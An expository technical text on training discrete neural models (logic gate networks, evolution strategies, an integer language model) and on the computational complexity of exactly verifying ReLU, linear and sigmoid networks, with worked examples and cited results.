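A logic gate network is a circuit in which each node takes two bits and outputs one. Two bits have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, including AND, OR, XOR and trivial ones that pass on one input. The software picks the wiring at random before training, and training chooses the gates. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible choices at about 10^462,382 for a network that classifies handwritten digits, which is too many to try them all.

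Petersen and colleagues made such circuits trainable with a continuous relaxation, which replaces a discrete choice with a continuous one. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes two parts of this relaxation, the first of which replaces each gate with a continuous function that agrees with it on 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. If a and b are the probabilities that two independent bits are 1, the XOR formula gives the probability that exactly one of them is 1. The absolute-difference network is a different continuous replacement for XOR. At a = b = 0.5, it outputs 0, while a + b − 2ab gives 0.5.

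The second part deals with the choice of gate. During training, each node outputs a weighted average of all 16 continuous gates:

f(a, b) = p1·h1(a, b) + … + p16·h16(a, b)

Here hᵢ is the i-th gate and pᵢ is its share. The shares come from 16 adjustable scores zᵢ through the softmax formula, in which pᵢ is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of all 16 such terms. The shares are therefore positive and add up to 1. The slope of the output in a score is

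∂f/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(hᵢ − f)

If the output is too low, gradient descent raises the scores of the gates whose output is above the node's average and lowers the others.

Suppose a single node has to learn XOR and starts with equal scores, so every share is 1/16. On any pair of input bits, eight of the 16 gates output 1, so the node outputs 0.5. With half the squared error as the loss, each of the four input pairs contributes −1/64 to the derivative with respect to a gate's score if the gate gives the right answer for that pair, and +1/64 if it gives the wrong one.

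| Gate | Input pairs on which it matches XOR | Derivative of the total loss in its score |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 4 | −1/16 |
| OR | 3 | −1/32 |
| Pass on the first input | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | +1/32 |
| XNOR (the opposite of XOR) | 0 | +1/16 |

The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the score of XOR the most. Nobody had to try the gates one at a time.

### The accuracy lost in hardening

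After training, the software hardens the network by keeping only the highest-scoring gate at each node, so the resulting circuit differs from the function that gradient descent was improving. Yousefi and colleagues report that hardening lowers accuracy by about 3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In deeper networks, the gap was larger and took longer to close during training. It was small on digit images.

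*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example of a node that hardening changes for the worse. The node's shares are 0.4 for "pass on A", 0.3 for "pass on B" and 0.3 for OR. On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, so it behaves most like OR. But hardening selects the gate with the largest share, "pass on A", and the output on (0,1) drops from 0.6 to 0. The cause is redundancy among the 16 gates, since several of them can contribute to the same behaviour.

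Yousefi and colleagues made training resemble the final circuit more closely. Each forward pass adds random noise to the 16 scores and uses only the gate with the highest result. The backward pass uses the slopes of a soft mixture, which makes the method a straight-through estimator for the choice of gate. It cut the accuracy gap by 98% and made training up to 4.5 times faster. They attribute part of the improvement to the noise, which repeatedly swaps gates with similar scores. Training then favours scores for which such a swap does little harm, and hardening is the same kind of swap. In their analysis, the noise acts approximately as a penalty on the curvature of the loss.

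*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that the top-scoring gates may not form the best discrete network, even if hardening doesn't reduce accuracy. Every discrete circuit is also a possible soft network, but the best soft network may lie far from any good circuit.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies don't use any derivative of the model. They need only a reward f for each setting of the weights, where higher is better, so they can handle a model made of whole numbers or a reward that records only whether an answer was right. Instead of the reward at the current weights μ, they increase the average reward of randomly perturbed copies:

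J(μ) = E[f(μ + σv)]

The list v contains an independent standard normal random number for each weight, σ sets the size of the perturbations, and E stands for the average over v. If p is the bell-shaped density of the perturbation σv, the average is an integral over all possible weights x:

J(μ) = ∫ f(x) p(x − μ) dx

In this form μ appears only in p, so f needs no derivative. The gradient of p(x − μ) with respect to μ is p(x − μ)·(x − μ)/σ². Since x − μ = σv, this gives

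∇J(μ) = (1/σ) E[v·f(μ + σv)]

The standard way to estimate this gradient is to draw N perturbations, multiply each by the reward it produced, average the results and divide by σ. The weights then move towards the perturbations that produced higher rewards. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) adapts this estimator to large networks.

J(μ) is the average of f over Gaussian perturbations of μ with standard deviation σ. This smooths f, so J has a slope even where f is flat or jumps. For example, let f be a step function that gives a reward of 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. At μ = −1, f has slope 0. With σ = 1, about 16% of the perturbed copies of μ land above 0 and earn a reward, and J has slope 0.24. With σ = 0.1, almost none do, and J's slope is about 10⁻²¹. The perturbations therefore have to be large enough to reach the jump for J's slope to be useful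 in training.

When the reward does have a gradient, evolution strategies can recover it. Sarkar and colleagues prove that ∇J approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, if the reward is well behaved near the current weights and σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The method therefore still relies on slopes, which it estimates from rewards.

Evolution strategies and similar methods also save memory because they store no intermediate values for a backward pass. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, estimate that a 30-billion-weight language model needs about 600 GB to train with a standard gradient method, but only about 60 GB with forward passes alone. They acknowledge that gradient-free training has made slower progress than backpropagation.

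### The dimension penalty

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they align perfectly and 0 when they are perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine's typical size is √(2/(πd)), or about 0.00004 for a language model with 355 million weights.

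Averaging over many directions helps only slowly. Let g be the true gradient and z a random direction whose entries are all 1 or −1. For a small perturbation, comparing the rewards at μ + σz and μ − σz gives the estimate (g·z)z. On average this equals g, but its average squared length is d times that of g. The average squared error is therefore (d − 1)‖g‖². With n independent directions it falls to

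(d − 1)‖g‖²/n

*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) uses this formula to explain why large models are hard to train without gradients. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient takes about d directions, so the method loses its advantage over finite differences.

Ma and colleagues tested the penalty by training the 355-million-weight model from scratch, with one random direction per step. The loss stalled near 8.5, while AdamW, the standard gradient method for language models, brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. They then used the random perturbations to estimate only the curvature of the loss and computed the gradient by backpropagation. For a model with 770 million weights, this combination took 3.9 hours to reach a loss that took AdamW 7.5 hours. A rough estimate of curvature is useful because it only changes how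 far each weight moves, whereas a rough gradient can move the weights in the wrong direction.

One way to reduce the penalty is to split the model. Chaubard and colleagues train N separate parts, each on its own share of the text and with its own loss. Each search then covers only d/N weights, and the relative squared error falls by a factor of about N. However, the parts can't develop shared representations during training.

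### Why fine-tuning is easier

The penalty seems much milder when people fine-tune a language model already trained with backpropagation. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) improved a 7-billion-weight model's performance on small Sudoku puzzles with only 30 perturbed copies per step. They calculated that the weights moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit they moved along the gradient.

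For much of the training, all 30 copies did worse than the unperturbed model, yet the combined update improved it. Dailey and colleagues explain that in high dimensions, random perturbations of this kind all have nearly the same length. Curvature therefore lowers the reward of every copy by a similar amount, and the better directions can still be identified from the remaining differences. Averaging the 30 copies keeps the movement along the gradient but shrinks the irrelevant movement by a factor of about √30. The irrelevant movement that remains is harmful only in directions where the reward curves downwards, and in most directions the reward apparently hardly curves.

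In fine-tuning, the number of directions that affect the reward may matter more than the number of weights, and it may be far smaller. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites two supporting results. Liang and colleagues found that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement, and Morris and colleagues taught models mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 numbers. Training from scratch lacks this advantage because it doesn't start from a pretrained model.

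Researchers disagree about how much random movement is safe. *Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that such movement can make training unstable, and restricts the search to a small space built from directions known to reduce the loss. Also, no fixed number of copies always suffices. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes conflicting reports about how many are needed partly to the reward. A finely graded reward can distinguish two slightly different models, but a right-or-wrong reward often gives them the same result, which leaves nothing to learn from. Some apparent failures with few copies came from how the software rescaled rewards, and disappeared when the researchers turned the rescaling off.

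*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often take many GPU-hours even for fine-tuning.

### A language model made of integers

In the most ambitious test so far, Sarkar and colleagues tried to train a language model from scratch without gradients or continuous weights. They first needed a faster way to train with large populations of perturbed copies of a model. Perturbing every entry of an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix separately takes 67 million random numbers per copy. They instead multiplied a random column of 8,192 numbers by a random row of the same length, which takes 16,384 random numbers. This made training with large populations more than a hundred times faster for billion-weight models. The sum of many such perturbations can still change the matrix in complicated ways.

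The model is a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. All its weights are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127. It has no activation functions, so its only nonlinearity comes from clipping results that fall outside the allowed range. For each perturbation of the weights, the software runs the model once with the perturbation added and once with it subtracted, and records which version predicted the text better. It then sums the perturbations, flipping the sign of those that worked better when subtracted, and changes a weight by one unit wherever the total is large enough. Unlike the straight-through estimator, this method keeps no real-valued copy of the weights.

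With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions, so lower is better, and uniform guessing scores 8. A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, reached 3.58 after training with backpropagation.

That comparison shows that evolution strategies can train a small integer language model from scratch with no derivative of the model, and that extra computation can make up for limited data. It doesn't show that evolution strategies are the better way to train. The run with the largest population took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. Both networks had six layers and a width of 256, and both used 16 text sequences per step, but their architectures and number formats differed. The Transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent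 instead of the usual AdamW. The integer model had only about 4.9 million weights, and smaller populations did worse, with a population of two far behind.

Later results suggest that the method could be improved a lot. Chaubard and colleagues reimplemented it with 32-bit numbers and compared it with other gradient-free methods on models of about 8.44 million weights, giving each around 150 GPU-hours. The reimplemented method reached 3.19 bits per byte, while simpler random perturbations of a single network reached 2.89 to 3.04 and a model split into two parts reached 2.54. These figures come from a different collection of text, so they can't be compared with the 3.40. The split model's output layer, however, learned from exact gradients in a short first stage.

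Evolution strategies are already competitive for fine-tuning. Sarkar and colleagues used them to raise the average score of a 4-billion-weight model on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.0 to 41.4, the same average as an earlier reinforcement learning run with similar settings. They also converted the large weight matrices of a 7-billion-weight model to 8-bit integers and then fine-tuned it, and the model regained some of its ability to solve school mathematics problems.

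Premise 1 therefore needs weakening. Training at scale needs slope information that is easy to compute and points in roughly the right direction, but this doesn't have to be the true derivative of the finished model. Premise 2 is false if it means that the finished model must be continuous, since it can be a logic circuit or a network of integers. Training still uses something continuous, whether it is the real number stored behind a binary weight, a mixture of 16 gates or an average over perturbed copies. Discrete models can be trained with slopes from these stand-ins, but this lowers accuracy or requires extra computation.

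## Why exact verification of ReLU networks is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is hard because each unit can be on or off, and a verifier may have to consider an enormous number of combinations. Premise 3 of the argument attributes the difficulty to the models being continuous and numerical, but a network can be continuous, smooth and very large and still be easy to verify.

### Networks without activation functions

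Suppose every unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, with no ReLU or other activation function. Two layers then compute

A2(A1x + b1) + b2 = (A2A1)x + (A2b1 + b2)

which has the same form as a single layer. However many layers there are, multiplying out the tables of weights leaves one linear formula per output, such as y = 3x1 − 2x2 + 1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, this output is largest when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, so y never exceeds 4.

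When linear inequalities such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1 tie the inputs together, the same job takes linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear formula subject to such inequalities. Known algorithms do this in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that for networks of this kind, every verification problem that researchers had previously classified is solvable in polynomial time.

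Linear networks accept infinitely many inputs, are smooth in both their weights and their inputs, and can be trained by gradient descent. They have little practical use because they compute only linear functions, but they show that continuity or smoothness is not enough to make verification hard. The difficulty in a ReLU network comes from its kinks.

### Case splitting

A ReLU with weighted sum z follows one of two linear rules, giving z when it is on and 0 when it is off. Bollig writes every unit as a pair of alternatives like this, which turns the whole network into linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Linear programming can't handle the "or", so a verifier can go through the alternatives one at a time:

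1. Choose an activation pattern.
2. Replace each ReLU that is on by its weighted sum and each ReLU that is off by 0, which makes the network linear.
3. Add the inequalities under which the pattern is correct, z ≥ 0 for each unit that is on and z ≤ 0 for each unit that is off.
4. Find the largest output by linear programming.
5. Repeat for the other patterns.

At z = 0 both rules give 0, so it does no harm that both cases include that point. For the absolute-difference network with inputs between 0 and 1, the four patterns give:

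| First unit | Second unit | Inputs covered | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x1 ≥ x2 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| Off | On | x2 ≥ x1 | x2 − x1 | 1 |
| On | On | x1 = x2 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | x1 = x2 | 0 | 0 |

The output is therefore at most 1, which confirms the earlier two-case proof that it is at most 1.5. The linear program in the first row also finds the counterexample to the claim that the output is at most 0.9. With exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete.

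Exact verification is hard because there are so many cases to check. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ activation patterns, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. A verifier can skip many of them. In the example, once the first unit is on, x1 is at least x2, so the second unit must output 0 and the verifier doesn't need to split it. But no known way of skipping cases avoids exponential running time on every network.

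### Why the problem is in NP

The reachability problem asks whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP, using an allowed input that produces a forbidden output as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in that proof. Inputs are real numbers, and the proof doesn't show that, whenever such an input exists, at least one has few enough digits to serve as a certificate.

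Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which has one bit per ReLU, as the certificate. Solving a single linear program shows whether some input with that pattern is a counterexample. Their argument also implies that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, because verification takes polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. A network with ten ReLUs requires solving at most 1,024 linear programs, even if it has a million continuous inputs.

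No single activation pattern is enough to prove that a property holds. Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof of any kind.

Some specifications are even harder to verify. Wurm points out that the certificate argument is a special case of Sontag's 1985 theorem about formulas made of linear inequalities. By that theorem, the difficulty can rise by one level each time a formula switches between "there is" and "for all". A backdoor is a small patch of pixel values that forces a chosen classification whatever the rest of the image contains. Detecting one involves such a switch, because it means deciding whether there is a patch that works for all images. Wurm proves that when the pixel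 values come from a finite list, this problem is complete for the level above NP, so under standard assumptions no polynomial number of robustness checks can settle it.

### Logic gates made of ReLUs

Membership in NP only limits how hard the problem can be. Researchers show that it is as hard as anything in NP by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by AND, and each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables by OR. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Every problem in NP has an efficient translation into 3-SAT. So if every 3-SAT formula also has an efficient translation into a verification query, a fast exact verifier would solve every problem in NP quickly.

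The translation builds logic out of ReLUs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give these components:

| Purpose | Formula |
|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x |
| x1 OR … OR xk | 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − … − xk) |
| x1 AND … AND xk | ReLU(x1 + … + xk − k + 1) |
| Test that x is 0 or 1 | x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 |

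The gates behave correctly when their inputs are 0 or 1, but a verifier also considers every number in between, and fractional inputs can make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfied. For example, the clauses (x1 or x2), (not x1 or not x2), (x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x2) are unsatisfiable together because each of the four possible assignments violates one of them. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, however, the OR formula gives 1 for every clause.

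The test in the last row excludes such inputs. For x between 0 and 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0, so the left side equals x, which is 0 only at x = 0. Above 0.5, the left side equals x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is 0 only at x = 1.

For a complete translation, take the satisfiable formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2), which is XOR again. One ReLU per clause detects a violation:

c1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

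c2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The network has two outputs:

y1 = 1 − c1 − c2

y2 = x1 − ReLU(2x1 − 1) + x2 − ReLU(2x2 − 1)

The first output is 1 exactly when neither ReLU detects a violation. The second output is 0 exactly when both inputs pass the test, because neither input can contribute a negative amount.

| x1 | x2 | c1 | c2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
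| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The verification query is whether any pair of inputs between 0 and 1 gives both y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. Only (0, 1) and (1, 0) do, and these are the formula's two satisfying assignments. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Manino and colleagues' version needs a single hidden layer of m + 2n ReLUs. They used it to generate 96 test problems for verifiers, with up to 144 variables and answers known in advance.

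The test for whether an input is 0 or 1 is easy to get wrong. In the 2017 proof, an input x passed if ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) was at most ε, for some tiny ε. Manino and colleagues observe that every x between 0 and 1 passes, including 0.5. Sälzer and Lange fix this by requiring ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) to equal ½. The left side is the absolute-difference network with one input fixed at ½, so the condition is |x − ½| = ½, which holds only at 0 and 1.

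Exact verification is hard, then, because a continuous network can contain Boolean logic. The infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1 don't make the query above any harder, since the test discards all of them. The verifier still has to find the right truth values, just as it would for a circuit of ordinary logic gates.

A network can be hard to verify even if it consists entirely of copies of the absolute-difference network. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a network with one input for each point of a graph and one copy for each line between two points. Each copy computes |xi − xj| for the two points its line connects, and the network outputs the sum. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output equals the largest number of lines that can run between two groups when the points are divided in two. Finding that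 number is the NP-hard problem MaxCut.

This is because the sum is a convex function of each input when the others are fixed, so that input can always be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. Doing this for each input in turn puts every point in group 0 or group 1, and the sum then counts the lines between the groups. For a triangle the maximum is 2, because two of the three points have to share a group. Each copy has only two cases to consider on its own, but the problem is hard because the copies share inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar problem, in which the lines can have negative weights, to show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output.

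### Simple networks and few inputs

One might hope that the hard networks are complicated and that some simple restriction would exclude them. Sälzer and Lange tried several restrictions and found that the problem usually stays NP-hard. One hidden layer and one output are enough, with no requirement on the inputs except that each lies between 0 and 1. For the XOR formula above, their construction gives

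y = |x1 − ½| + |x2 − ½| − c1 − c2

where each absolute value stands for two ReLUs. The output reaches 1 only if both inputs are 0 or 1 and no clause fails.

The problem also stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is restricted to 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Networks whose only weights are −1, 0 and 1 can therefore be as hard to verify as any others, so quantising a network doesn't necessarily make it easier to verify.

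Limiting the number of inputs is more useful. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. A single layer of 100 ReLUs can therefore produce at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. With d inputs, the number of patterns grows roughly like nᵈ, which is polynomial in n for any fixed d.

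But the exponent is a serious problem when d is large, and it probably can't be removed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) translates a graph problem into network verification. The graph problem is to find k points, one of each of k colours, that are all connected to each other, and the resulting network has a number of inputs proportional to k. Under standard assumptions about the graph problem, the exponent in the running time has to keep growing with the number of inputs, even for one hidden layer.

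### Narrow networks

The translation from 3-SAT uses more units per layer as the formula grows, so narrow networks, which have many layers but only a few units in each, could still be easier to verify. Networks of width 1, which have one unit per hidden layer, can be verified in polynomial time because their output has few linear pieces and can't both rise and fall as the input increases.

At width 4, however, the problem is NP-complete even with a single input between 0 and 1, as Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*. Their construction encodes the truth values of a 3-SAT assignment as one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Successive layers extract the digits and check the clauses.

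The encoding uses only the base-4 digits 1 and 3, so every valid code lies either between ¼ and ½ or between ¾ and 1. The network's output for the first digit can therefore change gradually between ½ and ¾. Ordinary binary wouldn't work because its first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network's output is continuous. Another part of the network detects numbers that are not close to any valid code. If the verifier only has to consider valid codes, verification is already NP-complete with three units per layer. For arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, the complexity at widths 2 and 3 remains open.

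Continuity matters here because a single real number can hold any number of truth values. A 32-bit number has too few possible values to do this, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. Manino and colleagues did essentially this to find the right answers for some of their one-input test networks. The width result therefore depends on exact arithmetic, unlike the ordinary 3-SAT translation, which needs only one bit per input.

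### Noise in the weights

The networks that are hard to verify may depend on coincidences, such as several weights being exactly equal, that would never occur in a trained network. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, has hard cases of this kind. It can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but small random changes to those problems make it fast on average.

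Soltanalian shows that random noise doesn't make exact verification easy in the same way. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Even for networks with one hidden layer, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every choice of network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently.

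The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. For 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if every assignment violates at least 60 clauses. The verification query is whether the output can exceed 190.

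Noise has to shift the output by at least 10 to change the answer. Both this margin and the total effect of the noise grow with the number of clauses, but at the chosen noise level the margin is larger. With m clauses, the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses.

This proof depends on the large margin. In one experiment, Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of a small network and measured how much noise the proof's bound could tolerate in half of the trials. The tolerated noise stayed near 0.0011 when the margin grew with the number of copies, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when the margin stayed fixed. So noise could still remove the hardness of networks in which the answer depends on a single clause.

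This noise is random, and the weights are fixed again by the time verification begins. A separate problem is to decide whether any weights within given tolerances could make the network unsafe, for example after a memory fault. Wurm proves that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, like training, even for networks without activation functions and even when the tolerances are very small. When the weights are fixed, the output of such a network is a linear formula in the unknown inputs, which makes the network easy to verify. When the weights are unknown too, they multiply the inputs and each other, which produces polynomials and makes verification hard.

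### Networks applied repeatedly

A neural network that steers a vehicle runs again and again, and each decision affects its next input. Verifying the whole system means asking whether it can ever reach a bad state. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a simple version in which a ReLU network of width 4 turns four numbers into four new ones, and its output becomes its next input. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of repetitions:

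| Limit on repetitions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One application | NP-complete |
| T, written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

How T is written matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the query. A limit of one million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits, so a short query in binary can concern a very long run. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a certificate may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so hardness in this row doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

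For the last row, no algorithm can answer every query, however long it runs. The proof uses a network that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. The network stores the tape's contents in the base-4 code with digits 1 and 3, and multiplying by 4 moves it to the next digit. If the network ever reads an invalid digit, the fourth number becomes positive and stays positive. A verifier that could always decide whether such a network reaches a given region could also decide whether any computer program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

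Bournez and colleagues show that even estimating the smallest output the system can reach, to within any fixed error below ¼, is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable under the same three kinds of limit.

These networks are extremely sensitive to small errors, however. Each step along the tape multiplies an error by 4, so 20 steps multiply it by about a trillion. Bournez and colleagues believe, but haven't proved, that the two harder rows wouldn't apply to networks that never move two states further apart. On an actual computer, the four numbers have finitely many possible values, so the system must eventually repeat a state. This makes the question decidable in principle, although there may be far too many states to search.

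### Trained networks

The strongest reason to doubt that these theorems matter in practice is that nobody trains networks to encode difficult 3-SAT formulas, and solvers often perform well on NP-complete problems. Soltanalian states that the noise theorem doesn't predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* contains a similar caution.

There is also direct evidence that ordinary networks use few of their possible activation patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that randomly initialised networks have, on average, at most about as many patterns as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In the paper's experiments, the number stayed in that range during training, even when the networks had to memorise data, which should increase it.

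For a network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, the bound is 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. This makes the count far more manageable, though it is still a lot of linear programs. Images and text have too many inputs for the bound to help. For a small image with 784 pixels, it is 300⁷⁸⁴, which is much larger than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

Local robustness queries have another advantage, because many units never switch within a small region. Suppose the inputs of the absolute-difference network may each vary by at most 0.1 around (0.8, 0.3). Then x1 − x2 stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first unit is always on, the second is always off, and one case covers the whole region. A verifier only has to split the unstable units, those that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. If 20 of 1,000 units are unstable, there are about a million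 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Larger regions usually make more units unstable, so a network can be easy to verify near one example but infeasible to verify for a property that covers all inputs.

Unless P equals NP, the worst-case theorems still rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast for every ReLU network. Fast exact verification therefore has to rely on some special feature of the networks or queries. Soltanalian lists several that the noise theorem leaves open, including few inputs, few unstable units, outputs that only rise as the inputs rise, special architectures and safety margins that result from training. Engineers can influence most of these when they design or train a network.

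## Smooth activation functions and rounding errors

Exact verification is harder for networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, than for ReLU networks. The problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm can settle every query, though possibly slowly. For some smooth networks, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. This extra difficulty largely disappears if a verifier may give either answer in borderline cases. Exact answers also don't quite apply to the program that runs, because they assume real-number arithmetic and computers round.

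### Exponentials inside the network

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = e^z / (e^z + 1)

The tanh function is the logistic sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Exact verifiers for ReLU networks split a query into cases in which the network is linear. This method does not work for sigmoid or tanh networks, because no part of either curve is straight.

Even running such a network exactly is a problem. The value of σ(1), about 0.731, is transcendental, so its digits never end or repeat. A computer can calculate enough digits to show that two different outputs differ, but if the outputs are equal, the comparison will never end. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, warns that it might therefore be impossible to determine which output is largest, and so which class the network has chosen.

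The absolute-difference network illustrates this if sigmoids replace its two ReLUs:

y = σ(x1 − x2) + σ(x2 − x1)

Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the output y is exactly 1 for every input, so the network can't work as an XOR gate, but it is a good test case. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1. A program that only calculates digits gets 1.000000 and can't rule out that a later digit will take y above 1. One line of algebra proves this specification, but a verifier needs a method that works for every network.

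### Tarski's problem

In 1951 the logician Alfred Tarski published a proof that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true, if the statement is built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, "for all" and "there is". He asked whether this would still be possible if the exponential function were added. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this question is equivalent to whether an algorithm can verify all networks with a particular set of activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid.

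Reducing verification to Tarski's problem is simple. Replacing each y = σ(z) in a network with the equation (e^z + 1)·y = e^z turns a verification query into an instance of Tarski's problem, so an algorithm for that problem would also verify the networks.

For the other direction, they had to build multiplication and exponentials out of activation functions. They used the fact that a query can run an activation function backwards. A query asks whether suitable values exist, so the condition σ(a) = x forces a to be σ⁻¹(x), the number whose sigmoid is x. For x between 0 and 1, this gives the natural logarithm:

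σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x

At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. Because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, a query can now multiply two unknowns by adding their logarithms. Multiplication and logarithms are enough to define a restricted version of the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for deciding statements about this restricted version would solve the whole of Tarski's problem.

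The term ln(1 + x) comes from an unusual activation function called NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1), which Isac and colleagues needed for their proof. For networks that use only tanh, sigmoids and ReLUs, they therefore show that verification is no harder than Tarski's problem, but it could be easier. They also cite a proof that sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer can be verified exactly.

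Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers. The conjecture concerns any n real numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others, together with their n exponentials. It is true if at least n of these 2n numbers are always algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. Roughly, exponentials would then satisfy only the equations that follow from familiar rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. An algorithm comparing two numbers could search for an algebraic proof that they are equal while calculating their digits to find a difference, and one of the two searches would eventually succeed.

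Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give another proof that also assumes Schanuel's conjecture. They show that, if the conjecture holds, a simple set of axioms proves or refutes every statement of Tarski's kind. An algorithm could then decide any such statement by listing all possible proofs until it reached one for the statement or its negation. They also recall that Tarski's problem is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so answering his question with a yes would require proving something new about numbers.

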